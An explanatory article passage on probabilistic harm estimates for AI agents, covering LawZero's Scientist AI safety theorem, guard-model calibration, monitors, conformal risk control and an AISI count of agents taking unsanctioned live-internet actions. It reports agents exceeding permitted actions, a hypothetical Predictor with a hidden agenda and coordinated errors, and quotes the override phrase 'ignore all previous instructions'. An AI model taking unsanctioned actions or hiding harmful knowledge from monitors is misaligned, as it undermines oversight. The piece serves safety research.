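$d_B$ is roughly the number of independent ways Predictors in the band can err, and $\Psi_B$ measures how unusual the harmful pattern of errors is. Their product makes the bound small, while the other terms make it larger. $N_H(B)$ is the number of harmful patterns, $K_B^{\mu}$ allows for random starting weights that happen to make these patterns more likely, and $K_B(t)$ allows for training that makes them more likely.

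In the simplest case, errors point in random directions in a space with $d_B$ dimensions, and harm depends on $m_H$ of them. With $d_B = 10{,}000$ and $m_H = 100$, the harm-relevant dimensions account for 1% of the total squared error on average. If a Predictor is dangerous only when they account for at least 5%, the formula limits the share of dangerous Predictors to about $2\times10^{-90}$, but if the threshold is 1.2%, the limit is 0.39. The appendix derives the formula but has no data on which of these cases is closer to a real network.

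Real errors don't point in random directions either. Bengio and colleagues warn that the bound can fail if harmful errors lie along directions that barely affect the training error. This was true of the shared-folder question at the start of this section, where the wrong answer added only 0.000014 nats to the training error. They propose requiring that safety questions make up a substantial part of training, which helps with the kinds of harm that the engineers think to ask about.

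### Does training favour them?

The argument that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small relies on consequence invariance. No training signal points towards harm, so training could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident, through features such as the slope of the training error. The authors expect any such effect to grow with the complexity of the harmful pattern, not with the huge number of possible questions.

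One objection is that training selects for coherent networks, and a coherent network's errors can be coordinated. Low-error networks with random weights might make scattered mistakes, while trained ones apply the same mistaken idea everywhere. Training could then greatly increase the share of networks that are dangerous, even without any signal about consequences. Bengio and colleagues answer that a dangerous Predictor has to be accurate almost everywhere and wrong in just the right places, and that its false estimates would tend to conflict with its other answers. This is a strong reply to the worry about elaborate deception, but it is less convincing for one simple false belief that fits the data well.

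The paper proposes testing the assumption by training many networks and searching for dangerous ones among those with nearly the same training error. Finding many would refute the assumption, but finding none would not confirm it. Researchers could also check whether the features that steer training predict which networks are dangerous.

A simpler result in another appendix does not depend on the claim about $C_{\text{bad}}$. With unlimited training, the Predictor approaches the exact posterior, and the guardrail becomes as safe as it would be with exact probabilities. This result gives no assurance about any network that people could train in practice.

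### What the theorem leaves out

The definition of a dangerous Predictor uses the posterior, $P_n$, to measure harm. Suppose hypothesis C is true and the agent proposes a shared deletion. In the earlier comparison with leaving the files alone, the deletion raised the log-odds by 1.85 under the exact posterior, so a guardrail with $\alpha=2$ would allow it. The deletion would then cause harm with probability 0.90, but a Predictor that matched the posterior exactly would not count as dangerous if $A_{\text{safe}}$ were also 2. Bengio and colleagues consider it a separate question whether the posterior reflects a hazard at all.

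They also exclude honest errors from scarce data or limited computation, a rigged prior or dataset, and interactions between several Predictors. Averaging over uncertainty does not resolve it. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, the Scientist AI does not seek an experiment to decide between them. For the file agent, someone else would have to find out whether C is true.

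The theorem does not cover hostile users either, though LawZero expects the design to help. The system would record "ignore all previous instructions" as something somebody wrote, and the Predictor is not trained to follow instructions. An attacker could still target the program that separates claims from facts. Preventing misuse would require separate restrictions. Fornasiere and colleagues would let the public ask only factual questions and not questions about what agents would do, because asking what an expert chemist would do next, for example, is a way of asking for instructions.

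### Intractable posteriors and hidden knowledge

Exact posteriors are intractable to compute, so the Predictor will always be an approximation. Bengio and colleagues argue that computational limits add errors but give the network no incentive to steer the world, and that engineers can allow for the errors with a safety margin. If the output is never wrong by more than 0.02, a guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 can allow only actions with an estimate below 0.03. It would then block the shared deletion, at 0.031. Finding a margin that the error never exceeds is difficult, and the paper leaves measuring the error to future work.

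Another objection concerns latent knowledge, meaning information that a network holds internally but does not express in its answers. A Predictor might represent that a folder holds the only copies of its files and still output a low probability of harm. The proposed response is to require the Explainer to state its reasons in ordinary language and the Predictor to assign them probabilities, which feed into the final estimate. A misleading chain of reasons would tend to violate the rules of probability somewhere, and training penalises such violations.

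They concede that a network could contain knowledge that its output never puts into words. They argue that the theorem doesn't require solving this problem fully, because a hidden planner would still have to produce a coordinated pattern of errors, which they expect to be rare. This reply therefore also depends on $R_{\text{shell}}$ and $C_{\text{bad}}$.

### Criticism and progress by late 2026

Few independent assessments of the theorem appear to exist so far. The July 2026 note *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* addressed the earlier work, arguing that the cautious bound moved the safety problem into its main assumption. A similar objection is stronger for this theorem, because engineers can sometimes make realizability true by adding hypotheses, but they have no comparable way to make $C_{\text{bad}}$ small and can't measure it afterwards.

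LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and gives no absolute guarantee. It also claims no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The theorem supports a weaker claim, since it allows a safe and a dangerous Predictor to have the same training error. The guardrail also makes the system less useful whenever it withholds a harmless answer.

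No published results from a trained Scientist AI seem to exist yet. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million to develop it. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports plans for dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada and an office in Berlin. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable magazine article from November 2026.

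A full version would have to learn language from the contextualized data alone, because the design rules out starting from an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues suggest a cheaper experiment that drops this restriction. Researchers would further train a pre-trained model with the new objective and contextualized data, then compare its safety and accuracy with those of ordinary models.

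## Harm estimates for current language-model agents

LawZero's Predictor doesn't exist yet. Engineers who need a harm estimate today can take a score from a safety classifier or a language-model judge, or build a statistical model from records of the agent's past runs. They can also use labelled examples to set a blocking threshold without estimating any action's probability of harm.

### Safety classifiers

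A guard model is a language model trained to label a user's request or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe. Its score usually comes from the probabilities it gives to the two label words, rescaled to add up to 1. The score is the model's confidence that a text breaks a content policy, not a probability of harm.

Expected calibration error is the usual measure of how poorly such scores are calibrated. Researchers group predictions into bins by confidence, compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct predictions, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured this error for nine guard models on twelve benchmarks in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The lowest average errors were 14.4% for requests and 11.4% for replies, and they consider anything above 10% poor. Several models assigned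 a confidence above 90% to most of their predictions. One model, WildGuard, still classified requests well when they were rewritten to get around safety measures, but its calibration error on them was 34.9%.

A newer guard model comes closer to a Bayesian calculation. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, trained LLaDA-Guard to hide parts of a text and predict the missing words, once on the assumption that the text is safe and once on the assumption that it is unsafe. If $s$ is the difference between the two log-likelihoods, the score is

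$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{text})=\frac{e^s}{1+e^s}.$$

This is Bayes' rule with two hypotheses, each with a prior of one half. The average calibration error over seven benchmarks was 8.8%, the lowest of the 13 models compared. WildGuard's was 10.9%, and the largest Qwen3Guard model's was 13.8%.

The prior of one half is far too high for an agent whose actions are nearly all harmless. With this prior, a score of 0.90 means that the text is nine times as likely under "unsafe" as under "safe". If only one action in 1,000 is unsafe, the same ratio gives a posterior of about 0.009, so treating the score as a harm probability would overestimate the risk a hundredfold. Engineers can correct this if they know the base rate and the likelihoods are accurate, but LLaDA-Guard's likelihoods are only estimates based on a few random choices of hidden words.

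Calibration figures also depend on who measures them and how. On the ToxicChat benchmark, Liu and colleagues measured WildGuard's calibration error at 19.8%, while Lek and colleagues measured 8.0%. A small average error can also hide a large one on rare actions, just as a pooled failure rate can. For example, a classifier might give the correct harm probability for every deletion except the one in 1,000 that is in a shared folder, where it gives 0.01 instead of 0.90. Its calibration error would be only 0.09 percentage points.

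### Judges and risk scores for agents

Developers also use general-purpose language models to judge what an agent did. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that these judges' confidence significantly overstates how often they are right. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) compared judges' danger ratings, on a scale from 0 to 3, with human labels on 194 responses. The best judge had an agreement score of 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it flagged 24% of the safe responses. The judges tended to mistake a refusal that discussed a danger for a dangerous answer.

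Some "harm scores" measure task completion rather than the probability of harm. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, reports a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the agent completed the task according to a judge's checklist, as *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) explains. A score of 0.9 means that the agent did most of what the user asked.

A score that ranks actions perfectly can still fail as a guardrail if its threshold was chosen in a different setting. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) tested probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, after moving them from a setting where the model judges safety to one where it acts. In a Qwen model, one probe ranked every unsafe case above every safe one, but at its old threshold its balanced accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance. Choosing a new threshold from 24 labelled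 examples raised this to 0.97.

*NEXUS* (2026) describes a score for tool-using agents, computed by logistic regression on nine features of the agent's plan, such as its length and whether any step is irreversible or deletes something. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped correction curve to held-out plans, cut the calibration error by a factor of about 6.5. But the benchmark has only 428 synthetic plans, which left about 60 to fit the curve and about 64 to test it. That is too few to check a probability near 0.01, and a real company's plans may differ from the synthetic ones.

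None of these scores separates the hypotheses that fit the record. If a classifier outputs 0.03 for a shared deletion, engineers can't tell whether the score reflects a small risk everywhere or a little weight on a hypothesis like C, so they can't compute a cautious bound from it.

### Transition models learned from traces

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, estimate where an agent's current path is likely to lead. Their system, first released as Pro2Guard, needs an expert to choose a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. For a household robot these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state. The program then counts how often the agent moved from state $i$ to state $j$ in recorded runs, or traces, and estimates the probability of that move as

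$$\hat P(j\mid i)=\frac{n_{ij}+1}{n_i+k_i},$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of such moves, $n_i$ is the number of all moves out of $i$, and $k_i$ is the number of moves that the expert considers possible. From these estimates, standard software computes the probability that the agent never reaches an unsafe state. If it falls below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

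The formula is a Bayesian average. With two possible moves, it is equivalent to using a uniform prior on a single harm rate, so ten harmless deletions again give a 1/12 probability that the next one causes harm. But the program then treats 1/12 as the known rate and discards the uncertainty about it. This gives a 58% chance of at least one harm over ten more deletions, whereas averaging over the unknown rate gives 48%.

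In simulated household tasks, the monitor reduced unsafe behaviour by an agent based on GPT-4o mini, but many tasks went unfinished when the monitor simply stopped the agent.

| Response to a warning | Required probability of staying safe | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
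| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor on driving software in a simulator. With a required probability of 0.3, it warned of every violation between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead and raised no false alarms in safe runs. It raised a false alarm in 75% of safe runs when the required probability was 0.5, and in all of them when it was 0.7.

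These estimates came from only 30 traces per task or driving scenario. Wang and colleagues calculate that the household models need between 530 and about 100,000 traces to estimate the true probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. An error of 0.1 would still be too large for a guardrail with a threshold of 0.05. The driving models need 185 to 1,016 traces for the same precision, but only if the program drops the added 1s and assigns zero probability to moves that don't appear in the traces.

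More traces would not fix a badly chosen set of states. The method assumes that the future depends only on the current state, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy guarantee doesn't hold if the state descriptions omit something important. If the expert left out whether a folder is shared, the program would apply the counts from private folders to shared ones. In Bayesian terms, the expert has assigned zero prior probability to every hypothesis that depends on the missing fact.

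An unrelated system with the same name predicts whether a language model's reply will turn unsafe after its first few words. To check its predictions, *ProbGuard* (2026) samples 16 continuations of each opening. If the risk is 0.01, all 16 will be safe 85% of the time. This sampling measures the randomness of the model's own output. Sampling more replies from the file agent would show how often it proposes a deletion, but not whether the folder holds the only copies.

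### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control replaces the prior with a set of labelled past actions. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, apply it to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A trained model gives each proposed action a risk score, and the guardrail allows the action if its score is at most $t$. Given $n$ labelled actions and a risk budget $\gamma$, the method picks the largest $t$ for which

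$$\frac{1+\text{number of harmful actions with score}\le t}{n+1}\le\gamma.$$

The extra 1 covers the worst case, in which the next action is harmful and allowed. If the next action is exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that every ordering of all $n+1$ is equally probable, then the probability that it is both allowed and harmful is at most $\gamma$. This bound holds even if the scores are uncalibrated or bad at separating harmful actions from harmless ones, but bad scores lead to a low threshold, which blocks more harmless actions.

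With a harm budget of 1%, the conformal method needs at least 99 labelled actions before it can allow any action. The zero-failure bound needs 299 clean runs to put the harm rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The conformal guarantee needs less data because it holds only on average over the labelled sets that engineers might have collected. The threshold from an unlucky set can allow a harm rate above the budget.

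The guarantee is also weaker than Feng and colleagues say. Their formula divides by all proposed actions, so a 1% budget keeps the harmful actions the agent carries out to 1% of those proposed, not 1% of those carried out. If the guardrail allows only one action in ten, a tenth of the allowed actions could be harmful without exceeding the budget. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) instead applies the limit to the outputs that pass. It tests candidate thresholds in a fixed order using upper confidence bounds, so that the limit holds with high probability.

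On 150 harmful phone tasks, CORA had a harm rate of 4.37%, compared with 3.58% for the agent AutoGLM with no guardrail. CORA scored 85% on deciding correctly when to step in, compared with 40% for AutoGLM. On a second benchmark, CORA caught 76% of unsafe cases but also flagged 54% of safe ones. The conformal guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the 150 tasks, because people wrote them separately from the data that set the threshold.

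The same problem arises in the shared folder. A threshold set on private deletions gives no guarantee for shared ones, because the two aren't exchangeable. Feng and colleagues propose giving more weight to labelled actions that resemble those in the new setting, but this doesn't help if none of the labelled actions are shared deletions.

An average over mixed actions can hide a dangerous kind of action, so *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets a separate threshold and budget for each role that a field plays in a tool call. For the file agent, the folder path could have a stricter budget than the text of a log message. Fields with too few examples go into a pooled high-risk group, and the guarantee for that group covers only its average.

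*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses another variant, conformal decision theory, which doesn't assume exchangeability. It adjusts the threshold as losses come in and limits the long-run average loss. The method therefore needs someone to notice each loss, and it can't prevent the first one.

Conformal methods are the furthest of the three approaches from a posterior, since they never give the harm probability of a particular action. They may still be a good choice for engineers with a steady stream of similar, well-labelled actions.

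### Whether language models update as Bayesians

Instead of computing a posterior, an engineer could show a language model the deletion log and ask for the harm probability. The answer would be close to a posterior only if the model learns from examples as Bayes' rule requires.

One test of whether a language model learns as a Bayesian would uses the martingale property, which means that a Bayesian can't expect the next observation to raise or lower their estimate on average. With a uniform prior and ten clean runs, for example, the estimated probability of harm is 1/12. After another run it will be 2/13 if harm occurs and 1/13 if not. Weighted by their probabilities, 1/12 and 11/12, these average to 1/12 again. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied this test to language models and found violations. They also found that the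 models' uncertainty did not shrink with more examples in the way Bayesian learning predicts.

Those models are more than two years old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. But guard models show newer signs of the same problem. When Lek and colleagues revealed requests a few words at a time, several guards jumped from low confidence to near certainty at a phrase such as "credit card details", and moving the phrase could reverse the verdict. The experiment didn't test learning from examples, but such sensitivity to order would be a serious fault in a program that reads a log of independent runs.

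### A count from 122 runs

A count from 2026 shows that a correct posterior can be of little use in a new setting. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cyber security challenge 122 times with seven models. Agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August.

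With a uniform prior, the posterior for the rate per run is a Beta distribution with parameters 11 and 113. Its mean is 11/124, or 8.9%, and its central 95% interval is 4.5% to 14.4%.

This calculation assumes the same rate for all the runs, which is clearly wrong. Of the 19 actions AISI counted, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so Mythos 5 must account for nine of the ten runs.

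| Model | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Mean rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8.9% | 4.5–14.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 22.2% | 11.5–35.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 5.4% | 0.7–14.5% |
| Other five | 0 of 44 | 2.2% | 0.1–7.9% |

The mean for Mythos 5 is above the top of the pooled interval. The pooled figure depends mostly on how many runs AISI gave each model. Even the separate intervals are probably too narrow, because the runs were not fully independent. AISI found that the actions fell into a few connected groups and that some runs affected later ones.

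The estimate also depends on how $H$ is defined. An unsanctioned action is not necessarily harmful, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. If $H$ means actual harm, the count is 0 of 122 and the posterior mean falls to 0.8%. Both figures are rates per run, and a run contains many actions, so a guardrail can't use either as the probability that the next action causes harm.

The rates also don't carry over to ordinary use. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the intended limits. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

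Suppose the classifiers would stop 99% of these runs under one hypothesis and none under another. With everything else unchanged, the pooled rate with classifiers on would be 0.09% under the first and 8.9% under the second. The classifiers were off in all 122 runs, so the runs fit both hypotheses equally well, just as ten private deletions fit both A and C. Here, though, testers could get the missing observations in a sealed environment. Averaged over the posterior for the pooled rate, the chance of seeing no unsanctioned action in another 122 independent runs with the classifiers on would be about 90% under the first hypothesis and about one in 2,500 under the second.
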